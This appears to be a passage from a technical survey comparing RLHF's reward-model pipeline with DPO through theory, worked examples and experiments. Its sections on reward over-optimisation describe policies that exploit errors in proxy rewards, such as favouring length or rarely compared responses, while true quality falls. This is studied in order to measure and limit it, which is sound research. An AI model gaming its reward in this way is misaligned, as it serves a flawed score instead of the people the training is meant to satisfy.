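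Comparisons are also hard to use in a truly integrated method. A seller can work out what any order would have cost on a past day, but a comparison shows only which of two responses someone preferred. A single label is an unbiased estimate of the probability $\sigma(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2))$, not of the reward gap. Repeating the comparison a fixed number of times doesn't give an unbiased estimate of the gap either, because the expected value of any function of the labels is a polynomial in that probability, and the gap is its log-odds, which is not a polynomial. An estimate of $J(\pi; r^*)$ therefore needs some model of the reward. The alternative is to change the goal, for example to the policy's win rate against the responses in the dataset, which one can estimate by reweighting the comparisons.

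### What DPO gives up when its class is wrong

The gradients show where likelihood and value diverge. Write $\Delta r$ for the difference in reward between two responses $y$ and $y'$ to the same prompt, and let $\mu$ be the distribution of the pairs that people compared. With unlimited data, the calculations of Shi and colleagues give

$$\nabla_\theta J = \frac{1}{2\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(\Delta r^* - \Delta\hat r_\theta)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta\hat r_\theta\big],$$

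$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\mu}\big[(\sigma(\Delta r^*) - \sigma(\Delta\hat r_\theta))\,\nabla_\theta\Delta\hat r_\theta\big],$$

where $\ell$ is now the average per comparison. Both gradients are zero when every implicit gap is right, so the two objectives agree if $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy. Otherwise they make different compromises. The value gradient weights pairs by how often the policy would produce them, while the likelihood weights them by how often people compared them. The likelihood also measures errors in probabilities instead of rewards. Mistaking a gap of 4 for a gap of 6 changes the predicted probability only from 0.982 to 0.998, so DPO barely corrects it.

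Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 0, 2 and 2. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$. The best policy would raise B and C equally, but this model has only one parameter, $t$. It multiplies B's probability by $e^t$ and C's by $e^{2t}$, then rescales, so its implicit rewards are 0, $t$ and $2t$ apart from a constant. With unlimited data, DPO converges to these values:

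| Pairs compared | $t$ | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B only | 2 | 1.31 |
| A and C only | 1 | 1.55 |
| B and C only | 0 | 1.33 |
| All three, equally often | 0.90 | 1.56 |

The highest value this model can reach is 1.57, at $t = 0.75$, and an unrestricted policy would reach 1.66. DPO comes close when people compare all the pairs, but the policy it learns depends on data-collection choices unrelated to what people want.

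If the reward model has a separate score for each answer and the comparisons connect all three answers, the pipeline learns the true gaps. Its second stage then maximises the true value and finds $t = 0.75$. So when the reward model is accurate and the policy is too limited, the pipeline behaves like an integrated method, but DPO does not.

### No human data in the second stage

In most two-step problems the second step has data of its own. Heckman's second step uses workers' wages, which his model of who works never saw, so a joint fit can use the wages to improve that model. The pipeline's second stage has prompts and a reward model but no further human judgments. If someone wrote down a joint likelihood for the reward parameters $\phi$ and the policy parameters $\theta$, it would be

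$$P(\text{comparisons}\mid\phi,\theta) = P(\text{comparisons}\mid\phi),$$

and maximising it would return the first-stage estimate unchanged. The usual efficiency argument for joint estimation has nothing to work with here. If DPO needs less data than the pipeline, the reason must be that it searches a smaller or more suitable set of reward functions.

The two-step variance formula simplifies for the same reason. The only noise the second step adds comes from the choice of prompts and from sampling, and developers can reduce both without collecting more labels. Without that noise, the variance is $V = (G_\gamma/G_\theta)^2\,\mathbb{E}[\psi^2]$, so all the uncertainty about preferences comes from the first step.

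In the earlier example, where 73 of 100 people preferred B to A, the 95% confidence interval for the reward gap runs from about 0.55 to 1.44. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a reference policy that produces B 20% of the time, the best policy's probability of B could be from 43% to 82%. DPO gives the same estimate and the same interval, because with two answers both methods estimate only one number.

### When both methods return the same policy

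That agreement is a case of a general theorem. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, proved it first for a simplified problem with $\beta = 1$ and no reference policy. A bonus for entropy, which measures how spread out the policy's responses are, replaces the KL penalty. The classes match if every reward function in $\mathcal{R}$ is the log-probability $\log\pi(y\mid x)$ of some policy in $\Pi$, and every policy in $\Pi$ supplies one. Assume also that both methods optimise exactly and that each optimum is unique. The proof has three steps:

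- Both methods maximise the same likelihood over the same set of functions, so the fitted reward is $\hat r = \log\hat\pi$, where $\hat\pi$ is the policy from the direct fit.
- The pipeline's second stage maximises expected reward plus entropy, which is $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\hat\pi - \log\pi] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)$.
- This is highest when $\pi = \hat\pi$, and $\hat\pi$ belongs to $\Pi$, so the second stage returns it.

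The first step relies on maximum likelihood being invariant to reparameterisation. Estimating a variance gives the same fitted distribution as estimating a standard deviation, and a reward and the policy it implies are related in the same way. The argument holds for any set of comparisons, however small or unrepresentative, and does not require the true reward to be in either class.

A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* drops the uniqueness assumption and shows that the two methods have the same set of optima. This guarantee is weaker for large networks, which can often fit the same comparisons in many ways, so the two methods can still reach different optima within that set.

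Swamy and colleagues also describe the methods as projections, which find the nearest member of a set, using KL divergence in place of distance. The pipeline makes two projections. The first fits the reward model by projecting the comparisons onto $\mathcal{R}$, minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\text{data}\,\|\,\text{model})$, which is maximum likelihood. The fitted reward has an ideal policy $\pi^*_{\hat r}$, the reference policy reweighted by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$, and the second stage projects this policy onto $\Pi$ by minimising $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*_{\hat r})$. The second stage is a projection because of the identity in DPO's derivation, which holds for every policy, including those in a restricted class. DPO makes a single projection, from the comparisons onto the policies, by maximum likelihood.

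Because of the order of the terms inside the KL, the pipeline's projection onto $\Pi$ averages over the policy's own responses, whereas maximum likelihood averages over the compared pairs. The projection therefore heavily penalises a policy for producing responses that have almost no probability under $\pi^*_{\hat r}$, and penalises it less for rarely giving good ones. In the example with three answers, DPO can't fit the comparisons exactly, so it trades off errors among them during the fit. The pipeline with free scores fits them exactly and then selects a policy in $\Pi$ by value. Econometricians face the same choice when they decide whether to impose a restriction during a fit or project onto it later.

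Putting the reference policy back requires a further assumption, because the theorem still defines matching in terms of log-probabilities, while DPO's implicit reward is a log ratio to the reference policy. Swamy and colleagues assume that $\Pi$ contains the policies that would fit the comparisons best if any policy were allowed, both with and without the reference term. That is a strong assumption for real datasets. If people compare each pair only once, an unrestricted fit can keep raising the likelihood by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, and a language model never assigns a probability of exactly zero.

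Shi and colleagues avoid this problem with a different definition of matching, which requires $\mathcal{R}$ to equal the set of implicit rewards up to a constant for each prompt. The three-step proof then works with the reference policy included, and the two policies are equal even if both classes are wrong. In the example with three answers, a reward model limited to scores of 0, $t$ and $2t$ would fit the same $t$ as DPO, and the second stage would leave it unchanged.

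In real systems, the rewards that the reward model and the policy can represent match only roughly, even when both start from the same network, because the functions a network can represent depend on what it has to output. A reward model scores only the finished response, whereas a policy's implicit reward is a sum over words, and the probability of each word has to account for everything that might follow it.

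### Six predictions

1. **If the reward class and the policy's implicit-reward class match, the two methods produce equally good policies.** The theorem covers exact matching, so experiments can only test whether it is roughly true when its conditions roughly hold. A large gap between policies trained from the same network on the same comparisons would count against that, if further optimisation did not close it. Swamy and colleagues found such a gap on summarisation, with online DPO as the pipeline's second stage, so the approximation is already in some doubt.

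2. **The method that fits the smaller correct class needs fewer comparisons.** Change the true rewards of A, B and C to 0, 1 and 2, so that the one-parameter model is correct, and split $n$ comparisons equally among the three pairs. If only the policy has this restriction, average regret in large samples is about $0.78/n$ for DPO and $0.96/n$ for the pipeline. If only the reward model has it, regret is about $0.78/n$ for the pipeline and $1.49/n$ for DPO. Swamy and colleagues expect the second case to be common, because judging a response is often simpler than writing one. They add that a large network can learn a simple function from few examples, so the complexity of what it has to learn may matter more than its size. The prediction fails if simplifying the true reward, while leaving the best policy just as complex, does nothing for the pipeline's relative performance on small datasets.

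3. **Errors in the estimated reward reach the policy, and stronger optimisation makes them more costly.** Suppose the reward estimate is wrong by $e(y)$, and these errors are small relative to $\beta$. An unrestricted policy then has regret of about $\mathrm{Var}(e)/(2\beta)$, where the variance is over the responses of the best policy. For the same errors, halving $\beta$ roughly doubles the regret. DPO has the same problem with errors in its implicit reward. Evidence against the prediction would be an imperfect reward model whose scores kept rising together with true quality, however far the policy moved from the reference policy.

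4. **When a class is wrong, the ranking depends on which one, and DPO's result depends on which pairs people compared.** With unlimited data and exact optimisation, Shi and colleagues show that the pipeline does at least as well as DPO if only the policy class is wrong, and DPO does at least as well if only the reward class is wrong. If both are wrong and do not match, either method can win. The pipeline also becomes sensitive to the choice of pairs once its reward class is wrong. If one method kept winning by the same margin as researchers restricted first the policy and then the reward model, the prediction would be in trouble. So would it be if a clearly restricted policy converged to the same place after DPO on very different selections of pairs.

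5. **On-policy samples add no information about human preferences if their labels come from a reward model trained on the same comparisons.** This is an instance of the data processing inequality, which says that processing data cannot add information about its source. New samples may still make a good policy easier to find, and a reward model built from a larger or better-informed network does bring in something new. An online advantage alone is therefore weak evidence against the prediction. Much stronger evidence would be an advantage that persisted when the classes matched, both methods started from the same network, and ordinary DPO had fully converged.

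6. **Orthogonal corrections make the result less sensitive to errors in the reward model.** Such a correction brings the human labels back into the second stage. It checks where the reward model mispredicted people's choices, reweights those mistakes towards the responses the policy would give, and adjusts the estimated value accordingly. Halving a small reward error should halve the bias of a plug-in estimate of a policy's value, but cut the bias of a corrected estimate to about a quarter. The correction needs good coverage, because rare responses get very large weights and make the estimate noisy. If researchers added known errors to a reward model, with good coverage, and the corrected estimate's bias grew as fast as the plug-in estimate's, the prediction would be wrong.

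## How errors in the reward model reach the policy

A reward model is never exactly right, and how much its errors harm the policy depends on how training uses them. For an unrestricted policy with a KL penalty, an exact formula gives this harm. The formula is reassuring about small errors but much less so about large ones.

### The cost of a small error

In the derivation of DPO, the value of any policy $\pi$ under the true reward came to $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The optimal policy $\pi^*$ earns the whole first term, so the regret of any other policy is

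$$J(\pi^*; r^*) - J(\pi; r^*) = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

Now suppose the estimated reward is $\hat r = r^* + e$. The policy that maximises it is $\hat\pi \propto \pi^* e^{e/\beta}$, which is the optimal policy with overestimated responses made more likely and underestimated ones less likely. Substituting this into the identity gives

$$\text{regret} = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] - \beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[e^{e/\beta}\big].$$

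If the errors are small relative to $\beta$, the first term is about $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e] + \mathrm{Var}(e)/\beta$ and the second is about $\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e] + \mathrm{Var}(e)/(2\beta)$, with the variance taken over the optimal policy's responses. The difference is about $\mathrm{Var}(e)/(2\beta)$. An error that is the same for every response has no variance, so it does not make the policy worse.

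Take two responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, with $\beta = 1$ and a true reward gap of 1:

| Estimated gap | Probability of the better response | Regret | $\mathrm{Var}(e)/(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 73% | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 77% | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 1.4 | 80% | 0.014 | 0.016 |
| 2.0 | 88% | 0.067 | 0.098 |

Halving the error from 0.4 to 0.2 cuts the loss to roughly a quarter. The untrained reference policy has a regret of 0.12, so even with an estimate of 1.4, the trained policy achieves most of the available improvement.

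Sampling errors in the reward shrink as $1/\sqrt n$, so the regret they cause shrinks as $1/n$. Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, proved that if the reference policy covers the possible responses well, the number of labels needed to bring regret down to a small $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon$. Analyses that ignored the penalty's effect gave $1/\varepsilon^2$. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, extended the idea to problems with many successive decisions, where the learner knows the rewards but has to estimate the consequences of its actions. On seven small simulated problems, the corresponding variance formula matched the measured regret to within 2.1%.

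The same formulas hold for DPO, which has no separate reward model, because a policy trained with DPO is exactly the unrestricted optimum for its own implicit reward. The error is then $e = \hat r_\pi - r^*$. If DPO's implicit gap is 1.4 in the example above, its regret is also 0.014.

The effect of $\beta$ is less simple than prediction 3 suggested. Halving $\beta$ doubles the regret only if the variance stays the same, and the variance depends on the optimal policy, which changes with $\beta$. In the example, an estimated gap of 1.4 gives a regret of 0.011 at $\beta = 0.5$, slightly less than at $\beta = 1$, because the optimal policy now produces the better response 88% of the time, which lowers the variance. Regret comes closer to doubling when many responses are about equally good, because the optimal policy then stays spread out. With a very strong penalty, even a policy that has learned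 nothing can have low regret. At $\beta = 10$, the reference policy has a regret of only 0.0125 because the penalised optimum barely differs from it.

### Large errors and rare responses

For errors of any size, regret equals exactly $\mathrm{Var}(e)/(2\beta)$ when the variance is taken under some policy between $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$. *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for $f$-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) gives a bound with the same structure, using the average squared error under an intermediate policy. When errors are small, $\pi^*$ and $\hat\pi$ are nearly the same, so the variance is nearly the same under either. Large errors can shift $\hat\pi$ toward responses that $\pi^*$ would almost never give, and errors on those responses then affect regret.

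Suppose the reference policy gives a bad response 1% of the time. That response's true reward is 1 lower than every other response's, but people have rarely compared it with the others, and the reward model scores it 0.5 higher than the rest.

| | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Learned probability of the bad response | 1.6% | 60% |
| Regret | 0.012 | 0.81 |
| Small-error formula, variance under $\pi^*$ | 0.004 | 0.000005 |

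With the weaker penalty, the formula is wrong by a factor of more than 100,000, and the learned policy is far worse than the reference policy, which has a regret of about 0.01. The learned policy is this bad because the error is large, the penalty is weak and the response is poorly covered. The error would do little harm under a strong penalty, and people would probably have caught it if the response had been common in the comparisons.

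Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak for this purpose, both in the pipeline and in DPO. The penalty is based on the logarithm of the ratio between the new and old probabilities, which grows slowly. In the example, the learned policy makes the bad response 60 times as likely, yet its KL from the reference policy is only 2.1, so the penalty at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.21. They add a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio itself and would be about 35 here. Adding it to DPO changes one line of the loss. They prove that the amount of data their method needs depends on how well the comparisons cover a good policy, not on how well they cover every policy the model might learn.

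Regret does have a ceiling, which any policy that maximises $\hat r$ must respect:

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e].$$

This follows because $\hat\pi$ scores at least as well as $\pi^*$ under the estimated reward. So for large errors, the loss grows at most in proportion to the error rather than to its square. Liu finds that the change between the two regimes occurs where the error is about the size of $\beta$. The right-hand side of the inequality is how much more the estimated reward overestimates the learned policy's responses than the optimal policy's, and training tends to make this difference positive.

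### Choosing the highest score selects overestimates

A reward model's scores can be unbiased for each response and still overrate the highest-scoring one on average. If ten equally good responses have scores with independent normal errors and a standard deviation of 1, the highest score overstates that response's quality by about 1.5 on average. This overstatement grows to about 2.5 with 100 responses and 3.2 with 1,000.

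In this case the mistake is harmless, because every response is equally good. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a case in which quality varies as well. If true rewards and errors are independent and normal, the expected true reward rises with the score, but only by the fraction

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

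of the rise in the score. With equal variances, the policy gains half of what the scores promise. Searching harder is disappointing in this model, but it never makes the policy worse.

Quality falls only if the errors are larger, or more one-sided, for some responses than for others. Suppose the reward model correctly scores one familiar response at 1, while nine unfamiliar responses have a true reward of 0 and scores whose errors have a standard deviation of 1. A reference policy that gives the familiar response half the time has an average reward of 0.5. A policy that always chooses the highest-scoring response picks an unfamiliar one 79% of the time, and the average reward falls to 0.21.

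Errors in the estimated reward can reach the policy in both the two-stage pipeline and DPO because both are plug-in estimators. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates the problem with two responses whose estimated rewards are almost equal. If the higher estimate is much less certain, choosing the other response is more sensible, but both methods favour the higher estimate. The usual remedy is *pessimism*, which lowers a response's estimated reward according to how uncertain it is. Another is to correct the estimate with human labels in the second stage.

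### Over-optimisation in the reward-model pipeline

*Reward over-optimisation* occurs when a policy's estimated reward keeps rising while its true quality stalls or falls. Measuring this with human labellers would take an enormous number of labels, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, taken from the InstructGPT work. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They used 90,000 of these pairs to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using best-of-N or PPO, and tracked the gold score.

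The gold score rose at first and then declined, while the proxy score went on rising. With $d$ for the square root of the policy's KL from its starting point, the gold score followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d\,(a - b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive constants that depend on the proxy and on the method. The constant $a$ sets the early gains and $b$ how quickly over-optimisation consumes them. The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and the PPO curve at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, a KL of about 6, and then tested it up to N = 60,000, a KL of about 10. It still fitted, which makes it more than a convenient summary of curves they had already seen.

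Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both gave better gold scores. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but going over the same data four times did not. A larger policy (6 billion parameters) started from a higher gold score and gained less. However, its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same.

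This strongly supports the qualitative part of prediction 3 and fits the account of selection above. Independent normal errors cannot produce a decline, so the researchers attribute most of the decline to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. One of their examples is length. If longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

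The experiment is less informative about $\beta$. Most of the PPO runs had no KL penalty. In those that did, the penalty acted like early stopping, limiting how far the policy moved without improving the gold score at any given KL. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. The design also assumes the gold model is right. If people's choices differ from what they want, a policy can over-optimise in ways this experiment could not detect.

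### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no proxy score to track, but one can still plot quality against KL. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) did this for DPO, IPO and SLiC, which uses another loss function, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on about 92,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of $\beta$. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summaries to the ones in the dataset.

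With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL increased. Many runs did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse, so training for too many passes was not the only cause. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest was more robust, especially with IPO. The formula for PPO, with win rates in place of gold scores, had half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form found for best-of-N, fitted about as well as the PPO formula, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the rise and fall.

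The paper traces the problem to responses that nobody compared. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, which are equally likely under the reference policy, and the data contain two comparisons: A beat B once and B beat A once. The DPO loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probabilities, whether the policy gives each of them a half or gives each of them one in a million and almost everything to C. In a toy experiment with a small recurrent network and a single comparison, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that were not in the data.

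An explicit reward model lacks the same information, since neither comparison provides any information about C's score. In both methods, the result for C depends on how the network generalises. But in DPO that generalisation directly determines the probabilities, and no later stage samples C and scores it.

Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relationship between how often the implicit reward ranked a pair of responses correctly and how good the policy was. This makes sense if the errors that harm the policy occur on responses that it produces but the dataset lacks. A developer who checks only held-out pairs from the same dataset could miss these errors.

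These results also support prediction 3 for DPO, but less clearly. In the pipeline, a researcher can freeze the reward model and vary only how hard the policy optimises against it. With DPO, training longer or changing $\beta$ changes both the implicit reward and the policy. A decline could therefore come from a worse reward estimate, from stronger optimisation of the same estimate, or from both.

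### What has changed since

More recently, researchers have mostly accepted that over-optimisation occurs in both methods and looked for ways to limit it. For direct methods, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) proposes reweighting the training examples. For reward models, the main open question was how far a policy can safely move given the amount of data used to train its reward model. Gao's team had found that more data helped, but had not found a simple rule for how much.

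Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that with $M$ comparisons and a KL of at most $K$, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$. They reason that if response quality is normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the best of $m$ responses is at most about $s\sqrt{2\log m}$ better than average. A dataset of $M$ pairs contains at most $2M$ responses, which limits how good a response the data can identify. A KL budget of $K$ imposes a separate limit of $s\sqrt{2K}$, much as if the policy could choose among only $e^K$ responses. On this account, the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, because a smaller budget leaves gains unused and a larger one adds risk without adding information.

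To test the part about data, they used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion, trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score that each proxy could reach followed $\sqrt{\log M}$, with an $R^2$ between 0.95 and 0.99 across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method. This curve fitted much better than growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt M$. For the smallest proxy, however, they could not distinguish it from growth in proportion to $\log M$.

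If the gain is proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40%. This is consistent with the faster $1/n$ rate for small errors, which describes how quickly a policy approaches a fixed target, set by a fixed $\beta$. Aouad and colleagues instead study how ambitious the target can be. They selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, and their labels came from a model rather than people, so the rule is still untested on a complete pipeline.

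The problem persists without a separate reward model. Under DPO, quality rises and then falls as KL increases, much as it does in the pipeline. It is harder to say which method is affected more, because the two main studies used different models, tasks and judges, and neither trained both methods on the same comparisons.

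## How many comparisons each method needs

More comparisons make the estimated reward more accurate, but one method may improve faster than the other. According to prediction 2, the method that fits the smaller correct class should need fewer comparisons. In the example with three answers, the smaller class is the one with fewer parameters. A policy and a reward model built from the same network have almost the same number of parameters, so any difference between them must come from something other than parameter count.

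### Counting features

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, studied a case in which counting still works. The reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of the prompt and response. The policy is *log-linear*: its log-probabilities are a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, apart from the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The pipeline therefore estimates $d_R$ weights from the comparisons, and DPO estimates $d_P$. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, the true reward and the best penalised policy both have the assumed form, and both methods optimise exactly. With $n$ comparisons, the value lost to estimation error is then of order

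$$\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}\;\;\text{for the pipeline}, \qquad \frac{d_P}{\beta n}\;\;\text{for DPO}.$$

These formulas leave out constants, logarithms and terms for how well the comparisons cover the features.

Nika and colleagues conclude that the pipeline does better when data are scarce or when the reward has far fewer features than the policy, and that DPO does better when data are plentiful. With 100 features on each side and $\beta = 0.1$, their formulas give 0.2 for the pipeline and 0.4 for DPO at 2,500 comparisons. The two values are equal at 10,000 comparisons, and at 40,000 they are 0.05 for the pipeline and 0.025 for DPO.

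That crossing is misleading, because the two methods are the same in the most natural case with equal dimensions. Suppose the reward model and the policy use the same features, and the reference policy is also log-linear in them. DPO's implicit rewards are then weighted sums of those features too, apart from a constant for each prompt. Both methods therefore choose from the same class of rewards and return the same policy, provided that no limit on the size of the weights changes the result. Since a single policy has only one rate of loss, the discrepancy must come from the proofs. For the pipeline, Nika and colleagues use results from work on policies without a KL penalty, which do not give the faster $1/n$ rate that the penalty makes possible.

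The dependence on dimension is more believable. If developers set DPO's $\beta$ to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, as Nika and colleagues recommend, the formula for DPO becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the number of comparisons each method needs is proportional to its number of features. Learning a reward with 100 features would then take a tenth as many comparisons as learning a policy with 1,000. This agrees with prediction 2 when the reward has the smaller class, but the theorem for DPO does not cover the opposite case, in which the policy has the smaller class and DPO should do better. The theorem requires the policy's features to express everything that the reward's features can, so without redundant features $d_P$ is never smaller than $d_R$.

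Nika and colleagues also suggest that the pipeline has the advantage for large language models, which usually have more parameters than there are comparisons to train them on. The formula cannot support this, because $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ is above 1 when $d_R$ is larger than $n$, and no policy can lose more than 1 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Shi and colleagues object to how Nika and colleagues measure performance. Nika and colleagues measure how far a policy's average reward falls below the highest possible, without subtracting the KL penalty, although both methods maximise reward minus the penalty. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses and a reward gap of 1, the best penalised policy at $\beta = 1$ gives the better response 73% of the time, so its average reward is 0.27 below the highest possible, however much data there is.

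Nika and colleagues put this shortfall in a separate term and leave it out when they compare dimensions, so the objection barely affects that comparison. It matters more for their discussion of $\beta$. They point out that the pipeline can remove the extra term by setting $\beta$ to zero, whereas DPO cannot. Under the penalised measure, this is not an advantage. It is also risky in practice, because nothing then limits the harm from overestimated rewards.

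### When a simple reward needs a complicated policy

Nika and colleagues expected the two dimensions to be similar for single choices and to differ more when one decision leads to another. Writing a response is a series of such decisions, because a language model produces it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Shi and colleagues showed that two tokens are enough to make the best policy much more complicated than the reward.

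The reason is that the first token has to anticipate the second. Write $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the two tokens. Adding up the optimal policy's probabilities over all the possible second tokens gives

$$\pi^*(y_1) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)\,e^{V(y_1)/\beta}, \qquad V(y_1) = \beta\log\sum_{y_2}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid y_1)\,e^{r(y_1,y_2)/\beta}.$$

$V(y_1)$ is the *value* of the first token. It depends on the reward and also on what the reference policy tends to write next.

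Suppose a response starts with one of four words, A, B, C or D, and ends with a word that is either good or bad. The reward is 1 if the second word is good and 0 otherwise, so the first word has no effect on it. The reference policy chooses each first word 25% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy looks like this:

| First word | Reference policy's chance of a good second word | Value of the first word | Best policy's probability of the first word |
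|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.93 | 35% |
| B | 60% | 0.71 | 28% |
| C | 30% | 0.42 | 21% |
| D | 10% | 0.16 | 16% |

One number describes the reward, but the policy needs a different adjustment for each first word, and DPO has to learn these adjustments from the comparisons. Its implicit reward for a response is the sum of the words' log ratios. A good second word has a log ratio of only 0.07 after A, where it was already likely, and 0.84 after D. The two responses should get the same reward, so the first words' log ratios have to make up the difference. An explicit reward model doesn't need these adjustments because it scores the finished response. The pipeline needs them in its second stage, but it can calculate them from the reward model and the reference policy without more human labels.

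Shi and colleagues turned this into a statistical result. In their construction the reward is *sparse*, depending on only $k$ of $d$ features, while the policy that DPO has to learn generally depends on all of them. A reward model that exploits the sparsity has a squared error of order $k\log d/n$, where the factor $\log d$ arises because the relevant features are not known in advance. DPO's squared error is at least of order $d/n$. With $k = 50$, $d = 1{,}000$ and $n = 10{,}000$, and ignoring constants, these come to about 0.035 and 0.1, so DPO would need roughly three times as many comparisons to reach the same error. The same ratio should hold for regret when errors are small and the compared responses resemble the policy's own, because regret is then proportional to the squared error.

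The theorem's lower bound for DPO holds only when $n$ is of order $d^2$ or more, which is about a million comparisons here. The example has only 10,000, so the figure of 0.1 illustrates the formula but is not proven.

The other condition is that the reward model must find the best fit that uses only $k$ features to get the rate of $k\log d/n$. There are about $10^{85}$ ways to choose 50 features out of 1,000, too many to search exhaustively. The practical substitute is an $\ell_1$ estimator, which limits the total size of the weights and so pushes many of them to zero. Its guaranteed rate is $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, or about 0.19 in the example, which is worse than DPO's 0.1. Ignoring constants again, that rate is smaller than $d/n$ only below about 2,900 comparisons, far too few for the lower bound to apply. The $\ell_1$ estimator may do much better than its guarantee, but the two bounds do not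 prove that it beats DPO.

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) makes a related criticism, that the result needs unusual reward models and an estimation method tailored to one particular true reward. Ordinary reward-model training has no sparsity constraint, so a reward model would have to estimate all $d$ weights and would lose its advantage in this construction. The result therefore matters for real systems only if neural networks tend to find simple rewards without such a constraint.

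Shi and colleagues also compared reward learning with DPO on real data, using GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter language model from 2019. They trained on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of judgments about how helpful and harmless responses are. Reward learning performed better, as their theory suggests. This is one of the few experiments that vary the number of comparisons, but it is weak evidence for the sparsity explanation, because they trained one of the reward models for extra passes through the data, which could account for some of the difference, and because nobody knows how sparse the preferences behind a real dataset are.

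### Explicit and implicit rewards on the same data

A simpler test is to train both kinds of reward on the same comparisons, starting from the same network, and see which ranks new pairs more accurately. Swamy and colleagues did this for summaries of Reddit posts with Pythia, a family of open language models. They compared an ordinary explicit reward model, a model whose score is the log-probability of the whole response, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference policy's log-probability.

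The explicit model ranked held-out pairs most accurately and DPO's implicit reward least accurately. Scoring a response through its word probabilities reduced accuracy, and using the reference policy reduced it further. These differences appeared even though the models were versions of the same network and the held-out pairs came from the same source as the training pairs.

Swamy and colleagues then used each reward model for best-of-N, drawing responses either from the model before preference training or from a policy trained with DPO. As N increased, the ranking by win rate came to match the ranking by held-out accuracy exactly, although there were only three kinds of reward model to rank. The result does show that the explicit model's advantage extends to fresh responses from a policy. DPO's implicit reward could still pick better-than-average responses from the DPO policy's own output,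 but the explicit model picked better ones.

Razin and colleagues ran a broader comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. They trained one set of reward models on UltraFeedback, a large collection of comparisons between chat responses, and another on RewardMATH, which compares solutions to maths problems. They tested each reward model on pairs from the same source as its training data, pairs with similar content in different words, and pairs from a different domain, such as code. For the chat models, they made the reworded pairs by having GPT-4.1 paraphrase the test responses or translate them into French or Spanish. The table shows the average share of pairs that each kind of reward model ranked correctly, where guessing would give 0.5.

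| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same source | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Same domain, different wording | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| UltraFeedback (chat) | Different domain | 0.621 | 0.720 |
| RewardMATH | Same source | 0.971 | 0.972 |
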